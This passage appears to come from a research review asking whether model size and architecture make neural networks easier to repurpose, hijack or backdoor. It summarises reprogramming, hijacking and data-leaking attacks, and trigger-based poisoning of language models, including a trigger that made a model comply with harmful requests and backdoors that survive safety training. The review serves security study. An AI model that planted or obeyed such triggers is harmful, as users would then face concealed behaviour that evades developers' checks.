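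These results fit half of Zheng and colleagues' conclusion, that reprogramming is easier when the new task is simple. They also suggest that training adds facts and most of the detailed patterns that language requires. A random network lacks these, but it can still carry out a short procedure if it is wide enough and its inputs are in the right form.

### Failures in reading the answer

A search can also fail because the attacker reads the output badly. For example, a lookup table that matches each new class to one original label uses only the winning label and discards the other scores. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test the input program and the output mapping together, so they can't tell from a low score which one is at fault.

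Li and colleagues kept all 1,000 scores from ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier. They ran each training picture through the network once and calculated the average scores for each new class. They then assigned each new picture to the class with the nearest average, giving less weight to combinations of scores that vary widely within a class. This standard statistical method, called linear discriminant analysis, needs no gradients and no search for an input program.

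In the fairest comparison with earlier methods, across 12 image datasets, every method enlarged the images to the network's full input size. The new mapping averaged 69.1% accuracy. The best earlier mapping built without gradients averaged 50.7%, although its input programs were optimised for 200 passes through the training data. A mapping trained by gradient together with the program averaged 60.8%.

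The new method reached 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2018, much larger ImageNet classifiers reached no more than 69.1% on the same photographs, using a lookup table and placing each small photograph in the middle of a frame. The networks and methods differ, but an ImageNet classifier's scores evidently retain the information needed to sort these photographs, so the weaker 2018 results need not reflect a limit of the networks.

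Changing the input still mattered for some tasks. On SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, the new mapping alone got 60.6%, and 20 passes of optimising an input program raised this to 84.7%. The result for traffic signs rose from 75.9% to 84.5%. Li and colleagues attribute these gains to how much the pictures differ from the categories in ImageNet. A mapping can't separate new classes that the network's scores don't already separate, so the program has to change the input.

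*You Only Reprogram Once* partly covers a different way to repurpose a model, since without an input program its method resembles SnatchML. Both need the model's scores, so an attacker who sees only the winning label still needs a good input program.

### When the wrapper does the work

Even when reprogramming succeeds, the frozen network may contribute nothing, and this becomes harder to rule out the more an attacker or developer trains around it. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) examined methods that use language models to predict quantities such as electricity demand and road traffic. One of them, Time-LLM, is a form of reprogramming. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trains an input stage that turns measurements into something like word embeddings, and an output layer that turns what the model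 produces into a forecast.

The researchers removed the language model, or replaced it with a single small layer or block, and trained the rest as before. On 13 datasets with two measures of error each, at least one of the three simplified versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons. At least one also beat OneFitsAll, which adjusts some of the language model's own weights, in 19 of 26, about what chance would produce if all four versions were equally good, since three were compared against one. Replacing the language models' learned weights with random ones made no difference to the forecasts.

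*Context-Alignment* (2025) reports the opposite for its own forecasting method, which made larger errors as the researchers replaced more of the weights in GPT-2, an early language model, with random values. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, still finds little evidence that the language component contributes to such forecasts. Replacing weights with random values directly tests whether the learned weights matter, but the test is fair only if the random values suit the network. Badly scaled values can cripple the network, as they may have done to the untrained image classifiers, and make the learned weights look more important than they are.

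## Are larger models easier to repurpose?

Larger models are often easier to repurpose, but the published comparisons don't show that size is the reason. A company that builds a larger model usually also trains it on more data or gives it a newer design, and either change could help an attacker. A fair comparison would vary only the number of weights. Each of the available studies falls short of this in a different way.

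### Deeper networks of one family

The fairest early comparison comes from the 2018 experiments by Elsayed and colleagues. Three of the six networks they reprogrammed, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, belong to one family and differ mainly in depth. They have 50, 101 and 152 layers, and roughly 26, 45 and 60 million weights. All three were trained to classify the same 1,000 ImageNet categories.

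| Task | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original task) | 75.6% | 77.0% | 77.8% |
| Counting squares | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST digits | 95.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| MNIST digits with shuffled pixels | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6% | 63.0% | 62.1% |

Accuracy rises steadily with size only on the original task. In the counting task, the share of wrong answers grew sevenfold, from 0.34% for ResNet-50, the smallest network, to 2.37% for ResNet-152, the largest. The search for ResNet-101's program took 60,000 steps and the other two took 100,000, but this can't explain the trend, because ResNet-152 did worse than ResNet-50 with the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10, with identical search settings for all three, ResNet-101 beat ResNet-50 by more than four percentage points, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101.

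These differences are hard to interpret because each figure comes from a single program, and a second search on the same network might have given a different result. The CIFAR-10 programs did only one or two points better on the photographs used to find them than on new ones, so they were failing to fit those photographs rather than memorising them. A deeper network may simply make a good program harder to find.

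Size matters even less in comparisons between families. Inception V3 has less than half as many weights as ResNet-152 and classifies ImageNet photographs about as well (78.0% against 77.8%), yet its CIFAR-10 program reached 69.1%, seven points more than ResNet-152's. Inception V3 had some advantage, because the search for its program used 300 photographs in each step, against 180 for ResNet-152.

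The two ImageNet classifiers that Zheng and colleagues reprogrammed differ much more in size. AlexNet has about 61 million weights, and the standard EfficientNet for images 224 pixels wide has about 5 million. Despite this twelvefold difference, the reprogrammed models scored within one point of each other on both Arabic and Chinese digits, which are easy tasks. With 1,000 test digits, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

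### Wider networks

Existing networks can differ in ways other than size, so Ghorbel and colleagues built their own series to test whether spare capacity helps SnatchML, their method of matching a model's outputs to stored references. They trained four architectures to recognise emotions, each at widths from a quarter to two and a half times the normal number of channels. In most layers the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so the widest versions had very roughly a hundred times as many weights as the narrowest. The attacker then used each network to identify people, either from the collection used for training (CK+) or from a different one (Olivetti).

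On the CK+ faces, the accuracy of a small three-layer image network rose by about 13% as its width increased to 1.25 times normal, then levelled off. MobileNet, a compact design for phones, improved steadily by up to 6%. ResNet-9 gained only about 2%, and the transformer hardly changed. On the Olivetti faces, though, ResNet-9 gained 9%.

Ghorbel and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more vulnerable. They suggest that vulnerability did not rise with width in ResNet-9 and the transformer because even the narrow versions had more capacity than they needed. But almost any result would then fit the hypothesis, since a rise would be taken to show that spare capacity helps, and a flat line that the network already had enough of it. A proper test would need a separate measure of spare capacity, such as the width of the narrowest network that still learns the original task.

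They also attribute MobileNet's low accuracy to its small size, but another of their experiments makes this unlikely. The training data evidently mattered far more, since a MobileNet trained on emotions identified only about 7% of the Olivetti faces, while one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs identified 94%.

A wider network also gives the attacker longer feature vectors, which preserve distances better even when the weights are random. The error in those distances shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly as the vectors get longer, so accuracy could rise and level off in this way even if the wider network had learned nothing more about faces.

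Logits avoid this problem because their number depends on the original labels, not the network's width. One of the paper's experiments compares logits from a normal ResNet-9 with those from a version with a tenth of the channels. The narrow network was within 0.2 percentage points of the normal one on the original task, but identified only 14.4% of the Olivetti faces, against 23.2% for the normal one. On the CK+ faces, the figures were 21.7% and 25.7%. This is probably the best evidence that when two networks do their original task equally well, the larger one is more useful to an attacker.

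It is still weak evidence, because separate training runs seem to give quite different results. The paper gives two figures for identifying CK+ faces from the logits of an ordinary MobileNet, 14.8% in one experiment and 24% in another. That difference is larger than the gain from widening MobileNet. The ResNet-9 figures for the same task are 25.7% and 21%, about as far apart as the results for the normal and narrow versions. Ghorbel and colleagues would have to train several networks at each width to separate the effect of size from luck.

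### Newer image models

Recent papers on visual reprogramming, in which developers openly adapt image models, compare larger models and more varied tasks. Li and colleagues applied their one-pass output mapping, which needs no trained input program, to the small ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, and to ResNeXt-101, which has about eight times as many weights and was trained on Instagram photographs. Both classifiers received images of the same size and returned 1,000 scores.

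| New task | ResNet-18 | ResNeXt-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Models of car | 34.9% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.2% | 95.3% |
| Land use in satellite images | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| Traffic signs | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| House numbers | 72.3% | 56.5% |
| Average of 12 tasks | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The larger model, ResNeXt-101, was better on average. It was twice as accurate on cars, but no better on traffic signs and much worse on house numbers. Its scores apparently contain less of the information that distinguishes one digit from another.

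The result for house numbers also depends on the attacker's method. An older approach, which trains the input program and the output mapping together for 200 passes through the data, scored 85.7% on the larger model, ResNeXt-101, and 82.1% on the smaller one. ResNeXt-101 was therefore easier to repurpose when the attacker could change its inputs as well as reinterpret its scores, although it was harder when the attacker could only reinterpret them. Because the two models also differ in training data and design, it is impossible to say how much of any of these gaps comes from size.

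CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that measure how well a picture matches a piece of text, allows a better comparison because OpenAI trained every version on the same pictures and captions. Li and colleagues tested four of CLIP's image encoders, which process the pictures, on 11 sets of images with 16 labelled examples per class. The table shows average accuracy for three methods.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
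|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned pattern | 53.5% | 57.5% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Several patterns that work together (DVP) | 66.0% | 68.8% | 71.0% | 79.7% |
| One-pass mapping | 74.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 81.2% |

The two ResNets are the cleanest test of size because they have the same training data and similar designs. Doubling the number of layers raised accuracy by two to four points with every method. This benefit was small but consistent, whereas the results for the ImageNet versions of these networks in 2018 were mixed.

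The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was between five and nine points more accurate than ViT-B/32 with the methods in the table, even though it has slightly fewer weights. The numbers 16 and 32 are the width in pixels of the patches into which each model divides a picture, so a picture 224 pixels wide becomes 196 patches in ViT-B/16 and 49 in ViT-B/32. The later layers of the two models are the same size, and ViT-B/16 has fewer weights because its first layer reads smaller patches. Dividing the picture more finely improved accuracy more than doubling the layers of a ResNet did.

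The strongest encoder's advantage over the weakest shrinks as the methods improve. ResNet-50 trails ViT-B/16 by 21 points with one learned pattern, 14 with several and 7 with the one-pass mapping. ResNet-50 with the newest method has the same accuracy as ViT-B/16 with the oldest. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025), which introduced DVP, also found larger gains on the simpler encoders. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) improved on DVP by 6.3 points for ResNet-50 but only 3.0 for ViT-B/16.

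Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a model that is already right 80% of the time has less room to improve. But the pattern also suggests that weaker models seemed hard to repurpose partly because the attacker's tools were crude. A provider who judged a small model safe because the methods of a few years ago worked badly on it might have been mistaken.

Many of these tasks are also close to what CLIP already does. People write captions about pets, flowers and food, so a developer who uses CLIP to sort such pictures is mostly making better use of its original ability. Unsurprisingly, a better image encoder does this better. The results are weaker evidence about tasks that CLIP's makers never intended.

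### Prompt tuning and intrinsic dimension

The best-known evidence that size helps comes from language models. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant froze versions of the language model T5, with under 100 million to 11 billion weights, and trained only a soft prompt. On a standard set of language tasks, small models with soft prompts did much worse than the same models after full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. The gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at the largest size, where even a one-token prompt worked well.

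The versions shared a design and a collection of training text, so this is a better comparison than most. But the prompts also grew with the models. Each token is a list of 512 numbers in the smallest model and 4,096 in the largest, so a 100-token prompt went from about 51,000 adjustable numbers to about 410,000. The larger models were also already better at predicting text. Lester and his co-authors showed that one simple method becomes more effective with scale, but not which of these changes was responsible.

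Later work weakened the idea that only large models respond well to prompts. In *P-Tuning v2* (2021), Liu, Ji and colleagues placed learned values in every layer instead of only at the input. This gave them more control over the model, and they matched full fine-tuning on models from about 300 million to 10 billion weights. Small models therefore did worse in the earlier experiments partly because the method was weak, much as with the CLIP encoders.

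Another line of research studied the intrinsic dimension, which is how many numbers someone has to adjust to teach a model a new task. A researcher chooses some random directions in which to change the weights, and training can adjust only one number for each direction, which sets how far the weights move along it. Suppose a tiny network has the weights (1, 2, 3) and the only direction is (0.5, −1, 0.2). Setting its number to 2 adds twice the direction to the weights, which become (2, 0, 3.4). This one number changes all three weights, but only along a fixed line.

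If no setting of that dial makes the network perform the new task well enough, the researcher adds a second dial with its own random direction, and so on. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of dials needed to reach a chosen standard, usually 90% of the accuracy of a network whose weights can all change freely. A low number means that many different small sets of changes would work, so even randomly chosen directions are likely to allow one of them.

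In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied this to models that had already learned from large amounts of text. RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 200 dials to reach 90% of its full accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because about two thirds of the pairs do mean the same thing, and a model that always answers "yes" is already right that often. Still, 200 is tiny compared with the number of weights in the model.

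They also found that larger models tended to need fewer dials after the same number of training steps, and that longer training reduced the number too. Since a larger language model usually learns more from each step, the larger models in this comparison were probably also better trained. An earlier study, *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), found that the intrinsic dimension of a task varied little between networks of very different sizes when they started from random weights. Having more weights doesn't seem to make a task easier to teach unless the network has first learned something useful.

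The idea influenced LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models by training a small number of additional weights. It matters less for security, because this kind of fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so requires a copy of the model. Even if a model can be fine-tuned by adjusting only 200 numbers, no input program may be able to repurpose it.

### What theory predicts

A theorem from 2021 seems to explain why better models are easier to reprogram. Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, reprogrammed networks that recognise spoken words so that they classified other measurements over time, such as heartbeats and readings from engine sensors. Their theorem limits the error on the new task:

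new error ≤ original error + 2√K · W.

Here the error for one example is the straight-line distance between the model's list of probabilities and the correct list, which has a 1 for the right label and 0 elsewhere. K is the number of original labels. W is the Wasserstein distance between the logits for the original examples and those for the reprogrammed ones, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. If the original logits were 0 and 1 and the new ones were 2 and 3, W would be 2.

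The formula does not include the number of weights. *Model Reprogramming* (2022) concludes from it that an attacker should look for a model with low error on its original task and a program that brings the new examples close to the original ones. A larger model would help only if it improved one of these two things. By this reasoning, a small, well-trained network could be a better target than a large, badly trained one.

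But the formula gives no useful limit in the experiments. The speech networks were trained to recognize 35 words, so 2√K is about 11.8. Yang and colleagues estimated the distance as 1.83 on average for their better network, whose original error they give as 0.17. The limit on the new error is then about 21.8, but the error can't exceed √2, or about 1.4. The formula would rule out the worst possible performance only if the distance were less than about 0.11.

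The theorem is also false as stated, because W compares the two collections of logits without accounting for which label each example should receive. For example, a perfect classifier of cats and dogs might ignore the border of the picture, where the attacker puts the program. If the attacker gives it the same photographs but has fixed the output mapping so that "cat" means dog and "dog" means cat, the two collections of logits are identical and W is 0. The original error is also 0, so the formula gives an error of 0 for the repurposed classifier, although it gets every photograph wrong.

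A corrected version would measure the distance between the logits separately for each pair of matched labels, here the classifier's cats and the new task's "cats". If the labels are equally common in both tasks, the new error can't exceed the original error by more than the average of these distances. This version still supports the conclusion that good original training and good alignment help, but it still doesn't show whether size does.

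A model's size and original accuracy may be poor predictors of how well it can be repurposed. The two speech networks in the experiment learned from the same recordings, but one had about 200,000 weights and the other about 300,000. They recognised spoken words equally well, with 96.90% and 96.92% accuracy. After reprogramming, the smaller network averaged 89.4% over 30 new tasks and the larger one 87.4%. The smaller network did better on 19 tasks, equally well on eight and worse on three. The larger network had an extra component for processing sound, so this difference in design may have mattered more than the difference in size.

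Another theory does predict that deeper networks are easier to reprogram. In *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied a matrix that records how similarly a very wide network responds to each pair of training examples. Its smallest eigenvalue is near zero if the network barely distinguishes some combination of examples. They showed that, under certain assumptions, raising this eigenvalue for the original task lowers an upper limit on the training error for both the original and the new task. The eigenvalue rose with depth in all three families of image network they tested.

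Greater depth didn't always bring the predicted improvement. Three depths of each model family were trained on ten ImageNet categories and then reprogrammed to sort CIFAR-10 photographs. From the shallowest to the deepest, accuracy on the new task rose from 37.9% to 45.4% for plain convolutional networks and from 44.2% to 46.8% for VGG, an older design. For ResNet, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 46.9% and the error rose, although the paper's text says the error fell.

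Those results also depended on an unusually powerful input stage, which used about 5.3 million adjustable weights to connect every number in a small picture to every number in a slightly larger one. With an ordinary frame of 1,344 adjustable numbers, accuracy never exceeded about 16%, compared with 10% for guessing. The number of values the attacker could train seems to have mattered more than the model's depth. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) similarly objects that earlier theories, including these two, describe which models an attacker might reprogram but don't isolate how the input program and output mapping affect the result.

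### How to isolate the effect of size

Five other properties often change when a model gets larger, and each could produce a difference that looks like an effect of size.

| Property | Why it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Varied data may teach features that suit more tasks | AlexNet was far easier to reprogram after training on ImageNet than after training on Chinese digits |
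| Original accuracy | A well-trained model may give the attacker better features | Larger CLIP encoders are usually better at their original task too |
| Input resolution | A larger input shows more detail or leaves more room for a program | Widening the framed image from 64 to 224 pixels raised AlexNet's accuracy on Chinese digits from 88.4% to 97.2% |
| Number of outputs | More scores give the attacker more to compare | SnatchML did better with more of an ImageNet classifier's logits |
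| Difficulty of the search | A suitable program may exist but be hard to find | Untrained networks that had seemed to resist reprogramming often gave way in later experiments |

Better training data would make large models look easier to repurpose, while a harder search would make them look more resistant. If a study finds no effect of size, these two effects may have cancelled out.

To separate them, researchers could train one architecture at five widths, keeping the depth, input size and original labels the same. They would train each width on two datasets of equal size, one varied and one narrow, and repeat each run from five random starting points, for a total of 50 networks. Comparing the two datasets would show whether extra weights help only when the training data is varied. The repeated runs would show how much results differ by chance.

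The researchers would also save each network at many points during training, so they could compare wide and narrow networks that do the original task equally well. The wide network will probably have been trained on fewer examples by that point, so they should also compare the networks after equal amounts of training. If wide networks are easier to repurpose in both comparisons, better performance on the original task is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

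The researchers would then run the same attacks on every network. For reprogramming, they would keep the number of pixels in the input program fixed and run several searches with different settings until more effort stopped helping. For SnatchML, they would compress every feature vector to the same length before comparing it with the references, so that wide networks didn't gain an advantage just by returning more numbers. They would also run both attacks on random-weight copies of each width, with properly set normalisation layers. If width helped just as much in these copies, its benefit wouldn't depend on anything the network had learned.

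The choice of new tasks matters just as much. The researchers should include tasks on which comparing raw pixels fails, and measure how much each network improves on that simple method. They should also include tasks very different from the original one, since a larger model better at sorting flowers may be no better at counting squares.

All this would take only modest computing power for small image networks. Large language models would be much more expensive to test, because each size would have to be trained from scratch several times. Most researchers instead use models that companies have released, so they have little control over how the larger models differ from the smaller ones.

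## Does spare capacity help an attacker who can influence training?

An attacker who can add training data or supply part of the model can give it a new function, while one who can only query a finished model is limited to what it already computes. The model then has to hold the new function as well as its original one, so spare capacity should help. How much capacity the new function needs depends on what it is. A photograph classifier can read digits using many of the edge and curve detectors it already needs for photographs, but a list of random answers has no pattern, so the network has to store each answer separately.

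### Teaching a model a second task

The hijacking attack of Salem and colleagues uses a separate network to disguise examples of the new task. A disguised handwritten 7 looks like one of the owner's photographs, with some odd artifacts, but keeps features that mark it as a 7. It is labelled with the original category that stands for 7. Once the owner has trained on the mixture of original and disguised examples, the attacker disguises a new digit in the same way, submits it and translates the predicted category back into a digit.

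*CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker with far more control, such as a contractor who trains the whole model for a client. The contractor trains one extra layer that converts the model's output scores into answers to the new task, then leaves that layer out of the delivered model, which looks like an ordinary classifier to the client. The contractor can later query the model and pass its scores through the private layer to get those answers.

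In the table, a "clean" model is one that learned only the original task.

| Attack | Original task | New task | Original accuracy (clean model) | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem | CIFAR-10 photographs | MNIST digits | 89.2% (89.7%) | 99.0% |
| Salem | Facial attributes | MNIST digits | 81.6% (80.4%) | 99.5% |
| Salem | CIFAR-10 photographs | Facial attributes | 85.9% (89.7%) | 73.7% |
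| CAMH | Traffic signs | House numbers | 90.8% (91.4%) | 91.8% |

Salem and colleagues' attack needs a lot of data. They added 40,000 disguised images to the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. For digits, 10,000 worked just as well, but that was 17% of the training data. For facial attributes (eight combinations of makeup, smile and open mouth), reducing the number of disguised images from 40,000 to 20,000 cut accuracy from 73.7% to 63.2%.

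Limited capacity doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. When the researchers added the face pictures without disguising them, the same network scored 87.7% on photographs and 80.0% on faces. Networks that learned only one task scored 89.7% on photographs and 80.4% on faces. The target, ResNet-18, has only about 11 million weights, yet it could evidently learn both tasks with little loss of accuracy. Most of the shortfall on faces came from the disguise. Salem and colleagues also attacked GoogLeNet and VGG16, whose weight counts differ more than twentyfold, and got over 99% on digits and over 70% on faces with both.

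The number of labels was a more serious limit, because in Salem and colleagues' attack the new task can't have more classes than the original one. They tried a workaround that queries the model twice for each picture, but accuracy fell below 30%. CAMH removes the limit because its private layer, like SnatchML, uses all the scores rather than just the winning label. Even so, when He and colleagues trained a digit classifier to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign, its accuracy on the signs was well below that of a clean model, though still more than 60% as high.

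A larger network helped on that difficult pair of tasks. ResNet-34, with about twice as many weights as ResNet-18, came almost 10% closer to a clean model's accuracy. It gained about 4% when a classifier with 10 categories of photograph had to learn 100. On an easier pair, adding house numbers to a digit reader, the smaller network did better by up to four points in all four versions of the attack that He and colleagues compared. They also gave ResNet-34 more passes through the data and a stronger safeguard against overfitting. The results fit the idea that extra capacity matters only when the new task is hard, but a comparison of only two networks, trained differently, can't establish it.

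### Storing secrets in unused room

Random answers are a better test of capacity, because a network can't get them right by reusing what it has already learned. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) used them to leak private data. The attacker writes training code that an organization such as a hospital runs on its own records. The attacker sees only the finished model's answers, not the records or the training.

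The attacker's code adds meaningless pictures to the training data, with labels that encode private information. In a classifier that sorts faces by gender, "male" could stand for 0 and "female" for 1. The network memorises these labels while learning its real task. Once the model is in use, the attacker generates the same pictures, submits them and reads the private data from the answers, one bit at a time. Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces from a gender classifier this way. Storing the faces took 170,000 bits, or about 0.4 for each of the network's 460,000 weights, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point.

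They also trained a network of nearly the same size on the same collection of faces to recognise 530 people, a much harder job.

| Original task | Hidden bits | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 110,000 | 0.4 |
| Gender | 170,000 | 0.5 |
| Which of 530 people | 220,000 | 2.6 |
| Which of 530 people | 440,000 | 3.7 |

The two middle rows involve similar amounts of hidden data, but the face recogniser lost about five times as much accuracy. One possible explanation is that recognising people leaves less of the network free. If so, the attacker benefits from the capacity left over after the original task, which can't be determined from the parameter count alone. Recognising 530 people may also be easier to disrupt than choosing between two labels, regardless of spare capacity.

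Song and colleagues then varied size directly by building seven versions of another gender classifier, with between 16 and 112 filters (pattern detectors) in one layer, and hiding 11,000 labels in each. All seven were about equally good at the original task, but the smaller ones memorised far fewer of the hidden labels. Few other experiments compare networks that differ in size but not in original accuracy, so this is some of the best evidence that spare capacity helps an attacker. Each version was trained for 100 passes through the data, and the small ones might have memorised more with longer training, but the owner would have had to pay for it.

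### Tampering with a ready-made component

Developers often build a system around a component that someone else trained, such as a network that turns pictures into feature vectors. They add a small classifier and train the combination on their own data. An attacker who supplies the component could build a backdoor into its architecture, but the attacks in two related studies keep the architecture unchanged and make small changes to the component's stored numbers.

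Both aimed to make the finished system give a chosen wrong answer to one particular input, such as one patient's records, and behave normally otherwise. This is a much smaller addition than a new task, but it still tests whether complexity gives an attacker room to add something without disturbing the system's other behavior.

Zhang, Ji and Wang (2017), in *Modular Learning Component Attacks*, targeted a system that predicts a patient's next diagnosis. A component of the system turns each of 2,761 medical events, such as a lab test or a prescription, into an embedding. They varied the length of the embeddings from 50 to 200 numbers and, for each of four diseases, attacked systems with three types of classifier. The table gives averages over the 12 combinations. The last column is the share of other patients whose predictions changed, so a lower figure means a less noticeable attack.

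| Numbers per event | Attack succeeded | Other predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.5% | 1.04% |
| 100 | 75.5% | 0.89% |
| 150 | 79.0% | 0.66% |
| 200 | 81.8% | 0.47% |

Lengthening the embeddings from 50 to 200 numbers made the attack more successful and less noticeable in all 12 cases. One likely reason is that the attacker always altered the embeddings of 20 events, and so could adjust 1,000 numbers with the shortest embeddings and 4,000 with the longest. Having more numbers to adjust makes it easier to find a change that affects one patient and almost nobody else.

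The rise in success is less certain than it looks in the table. The percentages are all multiples of one thirty-third, so each seems to come from 33 patients, and in two of the 12 cases the improvement was a single patient. Elsewhere in the paper, embeddings of 100 numbers average 83.6% success with what appear to be the same settings, which is higher than the figure for 200 numbers in this table. The fall in side effects is steadier, and it comes from a comparison with an untampered system.

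*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar test on face recognition. The component was a large network trained to recognise 2,622 people, which the researchers adapted to recognise 500 others. At full size, the attack made the system mistake a chosen photograph for a chosen person 97% of the time and lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The researchers also made two smaller versions of the network by removing 25% or 50% of its filters and retraining. At one setting of the attack, the success rate was 28% higher with the full network than with the half-size one, and the tampered system's accuracy was 13.3% higher.

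Ji and colleagues also found that capacity can run short as an attacker plants more wrong answers. In a system for diagnosing skin cancer, planting one wrong answer succeeded 98% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Planting ten at once succeeded 90% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

Complexity in the rest of the system had the opposite effect. In the 2017 study, the attack succeeded in 87% of cases on average when the developer's own classifier was linear, and in 79% when it was a small neural network. In the skin-cancer system, adding one convolutional layer to the classifier cut the success rate from 98% to 80%. The attacker has to tamper with the component without knowing what classifier the developer will attach to it, and a more complex classifier is harder to anticipate. So complexity can help either the attacker or the developer, depending on who controls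 the complex part.

### Would a smaller model be safer?

Ji and colleagues conclude that shrinking a model is a poor defence because the smaller networks were also less accurate, but their evidence is not enough to show this. They report the accuracy of the tampered systems at each size. Without the accuracy of an untampered system at each size, we can't tell how much accuracy was lost to shrinking and how much to the attack.

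If an untampered half-size system was already about 13% less accurate than the full one, shrinking would sacrifice a lot of accuracy, as the paper says, but the attack would be no more noticeable in the small network than in the large one. If the untampered half-size system was as accurate as the full one, the attack would have caused the whole drop, a developer could have spotted it in an ordinary accuracy test, and shrinking would have been a good defence. The truth may lie in between, but the more of the drop that comes from shrinking, the weaker the evidence that complexity hides the attack.

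Shrinking a model doesn't always make it less accurate. Song and colleagues' smaller gender classifiers did the original job about as well as the larger ones and stored less hidden information. A developer may be able to shrink a model with almost no loss of accuracy if it is much larger than its job requires, but not if it has no capacity to spare. Song and colleagues argue for a "principle of least privilege" in machine learning, under which a model would capture only as much about its training data as its job requires.

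The order of compression and attack also matters. Ji and colleagues appear to have compressed the networks before attacking them, so the attacker could adapt to the filters that remained. A developer who compresses a component after it has been tampered with might delete the change along with the unused filters. This order is more realistic for someone downloading a component, but Ji and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it.

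Even a successful reduction in spare capacity would probably do little against the hijacking attacks. ResNet-18 learned both photographs and faces with almost no loss in performance on either, so a developer might have to remove a great deal of capacity before the second task no longer fitted. Reducing capacity is more promising against attacks that require the model to store many arbitrary facts.

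### Poisoning larger language models

Language models learn from text that companies collect from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers used to measure the threat by the percentage of the training text an attacker would need to poison. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of it would have to plant more pages as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text.

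Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed in some documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

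In practice, this favours an attacker who targets large models. 250 documents are still enough, and a company that gathers 20 times as much text gives the attacker more places to put them. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. But their reason is that the training data grows, and a small model trained on the same huge collection would be exposed in the same way.

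The main experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models were also trained on more clean text. Extra weights might have helped them learn the backdoor faster while the extra text diluted it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues partly tested this by training the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The results barely changed, so dilution seems to have been weak. In these runs, the 600-million-weight model with doubled text was trained on about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-weight model with halved text on about 20 billion. The backdoor was about equally effective in both, even though the larger model has more than three times as many weights, so size itself seems to have made little difference over this range.

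Spare capacity could hardly have shown an effect here, because producing gibberish after a trigger phrase is a very simple function that even the smallest model has room for many times over. The experiment measures how many examples a model needs to learn the behaviour, and gives almost no information about how much a model can hold. To test capacity, researchers would have to plant something large or difficult, such as thousands of arbitrary answers or a skill the model doesn't have. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would require more poisoned documents.

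The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data when the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They did not vary the model's size, so this result is only about the amount of data.

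Other research suggests that size does have an effect. Souly and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), which concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, and *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that backdoors are more likely to survive later safety training in larger models. However, the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did not come from the initial training on web text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive realistic safety training. In one of their experiments, a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-weight model's replies from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text. If larger models keep such backdoors for longer, an attacker could benefit from size even though planting the backdoor takes the same 250 documents.

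## Which architectural features, apart from size, give attackers new openings?

The central hypothesis of language-theoretic security (LangSec), a branch of software security, is that a program becomes more vulnerable as the part that interprets its input gains computational power. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues treat a program's valid inputs as a language, and the code that accepts or rejects inputs as a parser for that language.

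A program that accepts only dates written as eight digits can use a very weak parser. The parser reads one digit at a time, keeps track of a little of what it has read and stops after the eighth, so a programmer can check that it rejects everything else. Other programs accept input that is itself a program in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation. No general procedure can determine whether such an input will ever stop running, or answer most other questions about its behaviour, so no parser can reliably separate harmless inputs from harmful ones. SQL, the standard language for database queries, became Turing-complete when its designers added a clause for recursive queries.

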